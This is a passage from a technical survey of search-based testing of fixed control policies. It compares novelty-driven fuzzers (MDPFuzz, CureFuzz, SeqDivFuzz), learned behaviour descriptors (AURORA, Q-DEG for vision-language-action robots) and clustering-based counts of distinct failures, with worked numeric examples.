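Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one, so the method needs only two density estimates, one for single states (17 numbers) and one for pairs of successive states (34 numbers). Each estimate is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves with different centres and widths. Pang and colleagues adjust the curves slightly after each unusual run instead of refitting them, so scoring a run takes about 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs came before.

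The search starts with a pool of random test cases and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a test case from the pool. The chance of picking it is proportional to its sensitivity, which is the change in total reward after a small change to the start, divided by the size of that change.
2. Alter it slightly, check that the result is a valid start, and run the policy.
3. If the run fails, record the test case as a failure.
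4. If it passes, add it to the pool if its total reward is lower than that of the test case it came from, or if the density of its sequence is below a threshold τ.
5. If the density is below τ, update the mixtures.

Pang and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a threshold of 0.01. A new run has a density of 0.008, so its test case joins the pool. After the update, similar runs have a density of about 0.048, so a near-copy can join only if it lowers the reward.

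In this procedure, novelty only determines which passing test cases stay in the pool. The chance of picking one later depends only on its sensitivity. An unusual passing run therefore helps to find failures only if there are failures close to it. Otherwise it takes up tests that could have gone to more promising starts. For example, if 500 unhelpful test cases join a pool of 1,000 and all 1,500 have the same sensitivity, the unhelpful ones take a third of the remaining tests.

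Pang and colleagues reported that the mixtures helped. They tested five decision-making models for 12 hours each, three times, and found more crashes with the density score than without it. The difference was clearest for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For the first four hours, the search did about equally well with and without the score. After that, it found 37 more crashes with the score and almost no new ones without it. They also showed that the search covered a larger region of states with the score, but they measured this region with the same mixtures that had guided the search.

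### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion. They first found several bugs in the original program. In Coop Navi, a game in which agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the program filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their starting states, so many later tests began from situations already solved or lost. In Bipedal Walker, about 20 per cent of the alterations changed nothing.

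The program also departed from the published formula by capping each ratio at 1. An additional step could therefore lower a run's density, making the run look more unusual, but could never raise it. The program updated the mixtures with only part of each sequence, which Pang and colleagues explained as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs and compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignores the density score. The simpler version found more faults on all four original tasks except CARLA. With the Coop Navi bugs left in place, MDPFuzz did better than the simpler version, as it had in the original paper. This suggests that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

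Part of the simpler version's advantage was speed. On most tasks it ran as many tests in less than 6 hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. To remove this effect, Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented both versions from the published description and gave each a budget of 5,000 tests. They added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi to the original tasks, for a total of seven, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds (three for CARLA).

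The version without the density score found at least as many faults on every task. It found 175 per cent more on ACAS Xu and 33 per cent more on CARLA. Calculating the densities also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

In CARLA, the density score helped with the original program but hurt with the new one. Each result comes from only three repeats, and a tester cannot fully control CARLA's randomness. The capped ratios and partial updates in the original program may also have worked better than the published formula.

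Mazouni and Gotlieb varied the settings because a bad choice might have explained the poor results. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 made little difference because most densities were either close to zero or extremely large. Densities become this extreme because each is a product of many ratios. For example, the product of 99 ratios is about 10⁻³⁰ if each is 0.5 and about 10³⁰ if each is 2. The units matter just as much, since expressing one position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of a 100-state run by 10²⁰⁰, which can make every run look new. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the weight given to new runs, and none was clearly best across the tasks.

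Both versions found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks, but all three methods did equally well on Lunar Lander. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the policy on 4 million evenly spaced starting pushes. About 0.5 per cent led to failure, and these were concentrated in certain regions. A search that alters earlier test cases should do well when failures are clustered, so the result suggests a weakness in how both versions explore, with or without the density score.

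The replication is strong evidence that the density score doesn't increase the number of faults found, but weaker evidence about their diversity. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failing test cases in two dimensions. The three methods' maps looked alike on four tasks, but on CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing's failures were more scattered than either fuzzer's. These maps compare starting situations, not what the policy did. In Taxi, MDPFuzz had earlier produced some of the most varied final states while finding the fewest failures, so the score may make runs more varied without making them fail more often.

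In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, an updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes. They chose that version because of the replication, so later successes reported for MDPFuzz are not necessarily due to the mixtures.

### CureFuzz and the error of a prediction

CureFuzz measures novelty with two small neural networks instead of a density. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, give both networks the same structure. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, called the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output for every state that the policy visits. The novelty of a state is the squared difference between the two outputs:

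E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The target's output serves only to give the predictor something to learn, and the predictor learns it best for the kinds of state it has seen most often. Suppose the target gives (0.8, −0.3) for a state and the predictor gives (0.5, 0.1). The error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After training on many similar states, the predictor might give (0.78, −0.28), and the error falls to 0.0008. A run's novelty is the average error over its states.

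A brief mistake has little effect on this average, as with an occupancy histogram. If 3 of 300 states have an error of 0.25 and the rest have 0.001, the run's novelty is about 0.0035. A run with 30 mildly unfamiliar states, each with an error of 0.05, scores higher, at about 0.0059, although the first run may contain the more interesting mistake.

Unlike MDPFuzz, CureFuzz uses novelty to decide which test case to alter next. The chance of picking a test case is proportional to its energy:

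energy = exp(−αG) + exp(βN) + cD

G is the total reward of the run, N is its novelty, and D is how far its final state moves when the start changes slightly. The constants α, β and c set the balance between the three, and suitable values depend on the scale of the rewards. For a run with a total reward of −100, the first term is about 22,000 when α = 0.1, so a novelty term of 2 or 3 is negligible. When α = 0.001, the first term is only 1.1. A tester therefore still needs to know what rewards to expect in the task.

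He and colleagues tested CureFuzz for 12 hours on each of five models and repeated every experiment five times. They also ran it without the novelty score. G-Model, one of the methods they compared it with, judges novelty by the final state alone. The table shows the average number of crashes:

| Task | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 | 158 |
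| CARLA, imitation of an expert | 181 | 53 | 86 | 113 |
| ACAS Xu | 268 | 46 | 183 | 138 |
| Coop Navi | 85 | 29 | 52 | 185 |
| BipedalWalker | 658 | 367 | 126 | 281 |

Without its novelty score, CureFuzz found 44 to 84 per cent fewer crashes. This is hard to reconcile with the MDPFuzz replication, in which a search without novelty did at least as well. The difference may be because CureFuzz actively returns to unusual test cases, while MDPFuzz only keeps them in the pool. CureFuzz's score also takes only about 0.01 seconds or less to compute per test, compared with nearly a second for MDPFuzz on CARLA and BipedalWalker.

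But the version without novelty may be a weak baseline. It found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five models, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb's simple fuzzer, which also relied on reward and sensitivity, matched or beat MDPFuzz everywhere. A comparison with random testing would have helped to settle the question, but He and colleagues did not include one. They also used the original MDPFuzz program, so the bugs Mazouni and Gotlieb found in it may have lowered its results. *Learning from the Test* (2026) nevertheless adopts CureFuzz, using it to search for crashes and then reusing all the recorded runs as training data.

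### SeqDivFuzz and stopping a run early

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz score a run after it has ended, so they don't save any simulation time on that run. SeqDivFuzz tries to save time by stopping runs that look like earlier ones. It compares them using a Siamese network, which is two copies of one neural network with identical weights. Each copy turns a sequence into a short vector, and the distance between the two vectors shows how similar the sequences are.

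In the descriptions by Kang and colleagues and by Mazouni and Gotlieb, SeqDivFuzz's training takes place before the search begins. During a test, SeqDivFuzz pauses at set checkpoints and compares the states so far with a sample of reference sequences, called golden sequences. A vote over several comparisons decides whether the run is too similar to continue. If it is, SeqDivFuzz moves on to another test case.

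The saving is greatest when simulation is slow and the network is fast. On BipedalWalker, where simulation is fast, SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 test cases in the 12 hours of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, while random testing ran about 445,000. On CARLA the numbers were much closer, at about 2,070 for SeqDivFuzz and 2,380 for random testing.

Early stopping can also miss failures. Suppose a lander follows a familiar path for 200 steps, then fires the wrong engine and crashes at step 220. If SeqDivFuzz checks the run at step 200, the run still looks like many safe landings, so SeqDivFuzz may stop it before the crash. A method that scores complete runs would record the crash. The risk is highest for policies that behave normally until a late mistake, as well-trained policies often do.

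### No map of the behaviour covered

A novelty score can help to choose the next test, but it does not show which kinds of behaviour a test campaign has covered. Suppose a mixture is a single bell curve for the lander's sideways drift, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Drifts of 3 to the left and 3 to the right both have a density of about 0.0044, so a tester can tell from the score that both are rare, but not that they are in opposite directions. A behaviour descriptor would put the two runs in different cells, and an empty cell between them would show the tester which behaviour is still untested.

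The scores therefore cannot replace a descriptor in MAP-Elites. As with entropy, different failures would share a cell, and a run's cell would change over time because its score falls as similar runs accumulate. An untrained predictor gives the first run of a campaign a high score whatever the policy does, but would give an identical run a low score a thousand tests later. For the same reason, a tester can't compare scores from two campaigns or use them to decide that one policy fails in more ways than another.

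Distances between pairs of runs preserve more information than a single unusualness score for each run. With a Hamming or compression distance, a run where the lander drifts left is far from one where it drifts right, even if both are equally unusual. Novelty search can use such a distance without any coordinates, and the tester can group the runs afterwards. But the distances have no named directions, so they don't show what an undiscovered kind of behaviour would look like.

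He and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to count different kinds of crash. CureFuzz had no behaviour space, so they divided every state variable into bins and counted the cells that contained crashes. For the reinforcement learning policy in CARLA, the size of CureFuzz's lead depended on the number of bins:

| Bins per variable | CureFuzz | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
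| 10 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 29.8 |

With 5 bins the methods were almost equal, but with 100 bins CureFuzz found three times as many kinds of failure. On BipedalWalker, where the researchers did not use bins, every crash counted as distinct. The search worked without a behaviour space, but the claim that its failures were diverse depended on a grid the researchers had to choose.

### Unusual runs that do not fail

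A search for novelty finds more failures only if unusual behaviour fails more often than ordinary behaviour, and a good policy can recover from very unusual situations. Pang and colleagues showed this with the driving policy in CARLA by forcing the steering fully to the left or right in randomly chosen frames of 100-frame runs. When they did this in a single frame, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Doing it in half of the frames makes the car keep swerving from side to side, which any of these methods would rate as extremely novel, yet only 11.5 per cent of those runs ended in a collision.

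Failures can also cluster in a small region, and a novelty score steers the search away from that region as it becomes familiar. In Coop Navi, G-Model found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz, mostly with the agents near the edge of the permitted area. CureFuzz's crashes were spread more evenly over the area. Which result is better depends on the purpose of the testing. Leaving the edge early is right if all the crashes there have the same cause, but if they have several, a method that treats the edge as familiar may miss some of them.

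A tester can instead predict failure directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*. Their method, IIFuzzing, also stops runs early, but it stops runs that it predicts will not fail rather than runs that resemble earlier ones. In four test settings, it found 16.7 to 54.5 per cent more failures in the same time than the most recent fuzzer they compared it with, and the failures were more diverse. However, its predictions are based on patterns in earlier sequences, so it may stop a run that would have led to a new kind of failure.

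## Descriptors learned from recorded trajectories

A neural network can compress a recorded run into a few numbers. Unlike a novelty score, these numbers give the run a position in a behaviour space, so two equally rare failures can have different positions even though nobody chose the quantities that separate them. The tester still decides what to record, and a run's position depends on which other runs the network was trained on.

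### How AURORA works

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe AURORA, the best-known method of this kind. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder E turns a long record x into a short code, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the record from the code. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

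‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between a record and its reconstruction. The code has room for only a few numbers, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps the decoder most. That code is the behaviour descriptor.

Grillotti and Cully built AURORA to find new robot controllers. For a fixed policy and varying test cases, the steps would be these:

1. Run the policy from random test cases and record what happens.
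2. Train the autoencoder on the records in the archive.
3. Pick a test case from the archive, alter it, run the policy and encode the new record.
4. Find the nearest code in the archive. If it is further away than a threshold d, add the new test case. Otherwise the new test case can only replace that neighbour, and only if it does better on novelty and quality together.
5. Adjust d so that the archive moves towards its target size.
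6. At intervals, retrain the autoencoder on all the records in the archive, and recompute every stored code with the new encoder.

In the 2021 experiments, AURORA trained its network after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 rounds of the search, and so on at growing intervals, because the archive changes quickly at first and slowly later. In AURORA, each training session continues from the previous weights.

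The threshold needs constant adjustment because the codes have no fixed unit. A distance of 0.5 may separate two very different runs before a training session and two near-copies after it. AURORA therefore changes the threshold in every round:

d ← d × (1 + K(n − N))

Here n is the number of solutions in the archive, N is the target and K is a small constant. With N = 10,000 and K = 0.000005, an archive of 12,000 raises the threshold by 1 per cent. If the archive stayed at 12,000 for 100 rounds, the threshold would grow to 2.7 times its original size. A higher threshold keeps out new solutions but does not remove existing ones, so every ten rounds AURORA empties the archive and adds the solutions again under the current threshold, which some no longer meet. An earlier rule calculated the threshold from the overall spread of the codes. It became unstable when the code had more than four numbers,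 and in one task it left the archive almost empty.

### Richer records, more kinds of behaviour

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks and repeated each experiment 20 times:

| Task | Record of a run | Numbers in the record |
|---|---|---|
| a wheeled robot drives through a maze | picture from above at the end | 12,288 |
| a six-legged robot walks for three seconds | picture from above at the end | 12,288 |
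| a robot arm pushes an air-hockey puck | position of the puck at 50 moments | 100 |

AURORA's code had ten numbers. The comparison was the same search with a hand-designed descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. In all three tasks, AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as the search with the hand-designed descriptor. But the choice of what to record helped AURORA a good deal. In an overhead picture of the maze, for example, almost nothing varies except the robot's position.

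AURORA also found variety in features that the hand-designed descriptor leaves out. A picture of the six-legged robot, for example, shows how its body is tilted. When the code had more than two numbers, AURORA found more combinations of pitch and roll than the hand-designed search, and in some repeats the robot rolled onto its back. In air hockey, AURORA found more varied routes for the puck to the same place. Its solutions there used more energy than those of the hand-designed search, probably because an archive of limited size had to hold several routes to each place.

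In a follow-up, Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, removed the help that came from choosing a camera angle and a moment. They recorded the angles of the six-legged robot's joints and the position and orientation of its body ten times a second, which gave 18 series of 30 measurements, or 540 numbers per run. They then compared AURORA with searches that each used a descriptor designed for one purpose:

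- final position, for walking to different places
- the share of time each leg touches the ground, for walking forwards in different ways
- final yaw and roll, for different ways of ending up on its back

Over ten repeats, AURORA covered less of each space than the search designed for that space, but at least as much as the other two searches. The searches for final positions and leg contacts never found a way for the robot to land on its back, while AURORA did.

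This result is the best argument for learned descriptors in testing. A robot on its back is a failure in most walking tasks, yet neither of two sensible descriptors, both common in research on this robot, directed the search towards it. However, the result comes from a search over controllers, which can be made to do almost anything, and a single trained policy may never roll over from any start.

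Grillotti and Cully also tried the average of each of the 18 series as a descriptor, much like the mean hull angle in Bipedal Walker. AURORA's coverage was equal or higher in all three spaces, so the encoder must have kept useful information that averaging discards.

Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, measured the price of this generality on seven tasks. Each method had two hours on the same type of graphics card. The score adds up the quality of the best policies in a hand-designed grid, and the table gives the median of five repeats in thousands:

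| Task | MAP-Elites, hand-designed | AURORA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Maze | 422 | 458 | 9% higher |
| Ant, any direction | 304 | 400 | 32% higher |
| HalfCheetah | 3,050 | 2,450 | 20% lower |
| Ant-Trap | 453 | 354 | 22% lower |
| Ant-Maze | 2,980 | 2,180 | 27% lower |
| Walker | 645 | 459 | 29% lower |
| Ant, forwards | 908 | 582 | 36% lower |

MAP-Elites had an advantage because it searched with the same descriptors that determined the score. A loss of 20 to 36 per cent in five tasks is therefore moderate for a method that received no descriptors.

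AURORA did less well in Feiden and Garcke's comparison, where it never solved Ant-Maze in ten attempts, although an archive with random cells solved it five times. In *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025) compared AURORA with a similar control, which described each run by two randomly chosen state variables, read at random moments. Over 20 repeats, AURORA led to significantly better policies than this control in every task except Ant-Maze, one of the four tested. The learned codes seem to carry useful information, but the benefit depends on the task and the implementation.

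### Learning the grid as well

AURORA has no grid, so it compares each new run with the archive by distance. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) trains a network that learns the codes and the cells together. The cell centres are vectors in a list called a codebook, and each run belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest to its code. For example, a code of (0.30, −0.20) is 0.11 from a centre at (0.25, −0.10) and 0.20 from one at (0.50, −0.20), so the run goes into the first centre's cell.

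Training minimises the sum of three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖z − c‖² + β‖z − c‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, z is the code, c is the nearest centre and β is a constant. The last two terms look alike, but one moves only the centre towards the code and the other moves only the code towards the centre. The decoder receives the centre instead of the exact code, so the centres have to represent the runs well.

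Every five rounds, the method retrains the network on recorded runs, uses the new centres as its grid and reassigns every solution in the archive to a cell. If several solutions fall in the same cell, only the best stays. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis also limit the codes to values between −1 and 1. For the first 1,000 rounds, a new solution replaces the old one in its cell even if the old one was better, so that good early solutions don't block the variety the network needs for training.

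They tested the method on a wheeled robot, using a picture of its final position, and on a robot arm with seven joints, using the joint angles. In an open room, the method and MAP-Elites with a hand-designed grid both covered almost every final position, but MAP-Elites found better solutions. In an L-shaped room, the learned grid covered far more. The hand-designed grid extended over the whole square, including the part behind the walls, while the learned grid had cells only where the robot could go. Similarly, coverage for the arm was equal when all the joints worked normally, and the learned grid did better when some had a restricted range. Someone who knew about the walls or the restricted joints could have drawn a better grid by hand, so the learned grid's advantage in these tests was that it didn't require this knowledge.

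Testing a fixed policy is like the L-shaped room, because a well-trained policy produces only a small part of the behaviour that is physically possible. A learned grid would place its cells in that part and divide it finely, but the tester would lose the information that empty cells provide. If cells exist only where runs have already ended up, a full archive is no evidence that the search has found everything the policy can do.

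Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis also compared their method with AURORA, but could not reproduce AURORA's published results, even with the original settings and help from its developers. AURORA improved greatly when they added the limits on the codes and the early rounds without competition. Their own method did equally well without those early rounds.

### A learned embedding for the failures of a fixed policy

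All of these experiments searched for new controllers. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy fixed and searches for situations in which it fails. Its method, Q-DEG, tests vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. These models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but the testing problem is the same.

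A test case consists of 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and the reflections. If an altered test case no longer matches the instruction, for instance because the "bowl next to the plate" is now far from the plate, the program moves the objects as little as possible to restore the match. The model then attempts the task four times, and the test case's quality is the share of attempts that fail. If all four fail, Q-DEG sets the quality to zero, because the task may have become impossible.

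Q-DEG builds its descriptor from the activations of the last layer before the model produces an action, which are between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. It reads these activations at the start of each of the four attempts, averages them, and reduces the average to two numbers by principal component analysis. Q-DEG fits this reduction once for each task, on 32 random test cases, and then keeps it fixed, so the archive can be an ordinary grid of 100 by 100 cells.

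To choose new test cases, Q-DEG rewards the search for each test case by the amount by which its failure rate P exceeds the cell's threshold t. If P is higher than t, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards P. If every test case in a cell has a failure rate of 0.75, the first earns 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh only 0.26. This gradually steers the search away from cells where it has already found many failures.

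Zhao and colleagues tested three models on ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up a bowl. They compared Q-DEG with random changes to the standard scene and with a search that looked only for failures, and gave each method 3,200 attempts. Q-DEG produced the most varied test cases for all three models. It found about as many usable failures as the failure-only search for two models, and more for π0.5, the most robust one. A fourth method, which drew all 25 numbers evenly from their whole range, mostly created scenes in which the models always failed. It found no usable test cases for one model, and 29 and 179 for the other two.

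They then trained each model further on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes. The table shows the success rate in per cent, averaged over the standard tasks and over unused test cases from each of the three methods:

| Model | Before | After random changes | After failure-only search | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
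| π0.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

For π0.5, Q-DEG's lead over the failure-only search is small, and each method did better on the kind of test case it had produced. On the standard tasks and the random changes, which neither method had produced, Q-DEG was ahead by 2 and 5 percentage points. All the further training lowered success on the standard tasks, in the worst case from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, for π0-FAST after training on random changes. Training with Q-DEG lowered it least for π0-FAST and π0.5, while training on random changes lowered it least for OpenVLA-OFT.

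This is good evidence that diversity makes a collection of failures more useful for repair. It is weaker evidence for using the embedding as the descriptor, because Zhao and colleagues did not run the same search with another descriptor, such as the position of the bowl. It is also unclear how different the failures were. Q-DEG extracts its descriptor before the robot moves, so the descriptor captures how the model processes the opening scene. If the gripper misses the bowl in the same way under a red lamp and a blue one, the two failures may be put in different cells. The measure of variety has the same limit, since it compares pictures of the opening scenes.

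The rule about four failed attempts also has a drawback. If the model fails nine times out of ten in a scene, there is a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance that all four attempts fail, in which case Q-DEG treats the scene as worthless. A tester who wants to find the most reliable failures would need another way to rule out impossible scenes.

*RoboMD* (Senanayake, 2024) trains an embedding of images and language on a limited number of successes and failures. A second policy then learns to move through the embedding towards regions where the robot is likely to fail and away from regions where it succeeds. The method found up to 23 per cent more unique vulnerabilities than other vision-language methods.

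### What reconstruction keeps and what it loses

An autoencoder is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so the information it keeps may have little to do with safety. Suppose each record contains only the lander's horizontal position, with a variance of 4, and its tilt, with a variance of 0.04. The two are unrelated, and the code can hold only one of them. Keeping the position leaves an average squared error of 0.04, while keeping the tilt leaves an error of 4. Training therefore keeps the position, even if the tilt determines whether the lander falls over. Rescaling both numbers to the same variance removes this preference but does not make training favour the tilt.

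In their full-state study, Grillotti and Cully defend reconstruction with an equation from information theory:

H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b)

H(s) is the entropy of the trajectories, a measure of their variety. H(b) is the entropy of the codes, and H(s | b) is the information that the codes lose. Training reduces this loss and the search then spreads out the codes, so the trajectories should become more varied. However, all differences between trajectories count equally in this argument. When the policy is fixed, many differences come from where the trajectories start, so a search could raise the entropy by collecting the same mistake from a hundred starting positions.

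Coiffard and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to show that an autoencoder can treat inputs unevenly. An autoencoder that encoded each picture as two numbers gave large areas of the code space to zeros and ones, which are easy to reconstruct, and squeezed fives, sixes and eights into small areas. In a search with distance thresholds, the easy digits would fill most of the archive. Similarly, on Walker, the archive of ordinary AURORA contained too many poor policies.

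The most direct evidence on safety comes from driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether the internal codes of two driving systems can warn of failures. For VAD, which plans the car's path, unusual codes for the camera images and for the view from above were largely uninformative about failure. But a simple predictor trained on examples of failure did well with the 512 numbers that VAD uses for planning, so those numbers did contain relevant information. For LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes, unusual codes did predict large errors. The weakness has therefore been measured only for some systems, and only for predicting failures, not for telling them apart.

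Coiffard and colleagues replaced reconstruction with contrastive training based on total reward. Given three runs, the training moves the codes of the two with similar rewards closer together and moves the code of the third, whose reward differs, away from them. This helped on both walking tasks but not on navigation. It could do harm in testing, because a lander that always falls too fast and one that always tips over after landing may both score −120, and the training would pull the codes for these two failures together.

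Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, keep reconstruction but change how they measure distance. They argue that AURORA fills much of its archive with behaviours irrelevant to the task. Their extension keeps a list of solutions that proved useful. A new solution's relevance is 1 divided by its mean distance to the nearest solutions on the list, and the extension multiplies the new solution's distances by this relevance. At a mean distance of 0.5, the relevance is 2, so an actual distance of 0.3 counts as 0.6 and exceeds the threshold more easily. A tester could put known failures on the list to make the archive denser around them, but this would leave less room for unknown kinds of failure elsewhere.

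### Codes without names

A code such as (0.3, −1.2) has no unit and no stated meaning. Grillotti and Cully plotted their solutions by final position and coloured them by code. For the six-legged robot, the colours formed clear regions, but in the maze, some solutions with very different codes had ended up almost next to each other. This check requires someone to choose a quantity to plot, and it becomes difficult when a code has ten numbers. Q-DEG's archive is easy to draw as a two-axis map, but each axis mixes thousands of activations.

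The claim that developers find such codes hard to use is plausible but so far untested. Neither Grillotti and Cully nor Zhao and colleagues asked developers to diagnose a fault from the codes. In practice, a developer would probably replay one run from each region and name the region after what happens in that run.

### A descriptor that changes during the search

Retraining the encoder changes the code of every recorded run. Suppose a tester divides the space of codes into 100 cells and the recorded runs fill 40 of them. After retraining, the same runs may fill 55, so coverage rises by 15 cells without any new tests. A curve of coverage over time therefore means little if the encoder is retrained during that time, and so does a comparison between two campaigns that each trained their own encoder.

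This problem follows from how the method works, so no experiment is needed to show it. Researchers avoid it by measuring coverage in a fixed, hand-designed space, as in all the AURORA results above. A tester who uses a learned descriptor because they lack a good hand-designed one cannot do that. They could instead store the complete records and encode them all again with the final encoder. At 540 numbers per run, 10,000 runs produce 5.4 million numbers, which are easy to store, although camera videos would be harder.

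Retraining the encoder too rarely or too often can harm the search. With the six-legged robot, coverage fell significantly when AURORA retrained too rarely, because each session then changed the codes abruptly. When Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis retrained after every round, with a single pass through the data, the grid kept shifting and the results got worse. Retraining after every 100 rounds, with 100 passes, worked as well as their usual settings but required much more memory.

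Early runs can also have a lasting influence. In the maze, Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder from scratch on AURORA's final archive, and its two-number codes were much more orderly than those of the encoder trained during the search. Coiffard and colleagues tried to reduce this influence by deleting about 95 per cent of the archive at regular intervals. This helped in mazes, where early solutions all get stuck in similar places, but made no difference to walking. They also report that results vary widely between repeats, and attribute this to learning the space during the search.

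A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by fitting the encoder once and then freezing it, as Q-DEG does with its reduction to two numbers. This is more practical in testing than in a search for controllers, because the tester can record thousands of typical runs of a fixed policy before the search begins. But a frozen encoder may handle a new kind of failure badly. In Q-DEG, the two numbers retain only about half of the variance even for random scenes like those used to fit them.

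### Too few failures to learn from

Typical runs of a good policy contain few failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that about 0.5 per cent of evenly spaced starts in Lunar Lander failed, so 5,000 such runs would include about 25 failures. If an autoencoder reconstructs successful runs with an error of 0.1 and failures with an error of 1, its average error is 0.995 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.1045. Reconstructing every failure perfectly would lower this average by 0.005, about as much as reducing the error on successful runs by 5 per cent. Minimising the average error therefore does little to make the autoencoder learn how failures differ from one another.

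For failures, this is still only an argument, but there is related evidence. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis found that their network became biased because too many of its pictures showed the robot in similar places, and they had to remove near-duplicates. AURORA's archive does some of this filtering automatically because it excludes near-copies, so a rare failure has more weight in training than it would among all the recorded runs.

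Giving unusual runs still more weight can reduce coverage. One version of AURORA preferentially selected solutions that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. On the six-legged robot, its coverage declined after 5,000 rounds, and Grillotti and Cully suspect that outliers had filled the archive and disrupted the training.

Another option is to fit the descriptor to failures alone. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies principal component analysis to failures that two search methods had found in commercial driving software, which fails far less often than standard driver models. The resulting components, called eigenfailures, caused collisions again in the same traffic situations and in similar ones. But the search methods tended to overfit to the few situations used in training and to converge on a narrow set of failures, so a descriptor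 fitted to those failures can only reflect the differences among them.

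## Grouping recorded runs to count different failures

Fitting an encoder to failures requires many varied failures before the search begins. Grouping can instead be done after a test campaign, using whatever failures it produced. A program puts similar failures in the same group and counts the groups. Recent papers use these counts to compare search methods. The procedure requires no behaviour space or neural network, but the count depends on what the tester records and how the program chooses the number of groups.

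### From recorded runs to a count

The measure comes from INDAGO, a testing tool that Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella present in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). Later studies added the third of these steps:

1. Record one or two signals at every step of each failing run, such as the position of a car.
2. Add zeros to the end of the shorter recordings until all have the same length. Each run is now a vector.
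3. Shorten the vectors by principal component analysis.
4. Sort the vectors into k groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes.
5. Try different values of k and choose one by its silhouette score.
6. For each search method, count the groups that contain at least one of its failures.

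The silhouette score measures how well the groups are separated. For one run, let a be its mean distance to the other runs in its group, and b its mean distance to the runs in the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all runs. A score near 1 means compact groups that lie far apart, while a score near 0 means that they run into each other.

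Suppose six failures are each described by a single number: 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Splitting them into two groups, {0, 1} and {10, 11, 20, 21}, scores 0.63. Splitting them into three pairs scores 0.90, so three groups is the better choice. To avoid reacting to noise, INDAGO increases the number of groups only if the score is at least 20 per cent higher than the best so far. Here it is 43 per cent higher.

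The 20 per cent rule can also miss groups. If the middle pair moves from 10 and 11 to 15 and 16, two groups score 0.838 and three score 0.843. The data still contain three pairs, but the rule chooses only two groups. Because a silhouette score can't exceed 1, the rule never chooses more than two groups when two groups score above 0.833. It can't choose a single group, since the score needs at least two. A result of two groups may therefore mean one kind of failure, two kinds, or many kinds that form two distant clumps.

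The count of occupied groups doesn't show how evenly the failures are spread, so Biagiola and Tonella also compute an entropy. If ηᵢ is the share of a method's failures in group i, the normalised entropy is

H = −[ η₁ log₂ η₁ + … + η_k log₂ η_k ] / log₂ k.

The normalised entropy of the failures across groups is 0 if all the failures are in one group and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the groups. With four groups, failures divided 8, 1, 1, 0 and failures divided 4, 3, 3, 0 both occupy 75 per cent of the groups, but their normalised entropies are 0.46 and 0.79.

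Padding shorter recordings with zeros may make the groups reflect how long the robot stayed up more than how it fell. A simulated humanoid robot that stands upright has a height of about 1.4 in its simulator. If two of these robots fall in the same way, one after 50 steps and the other after 150, then for 100 steps one recording has heights near 1.4 while the other has padded zeros. The distance between the recordings is about √(100 × 1.4²) = 14. If both robots instead fall after 50 steps, with heights that differ by 0.1 throughout, the distance is only √(50 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.7.

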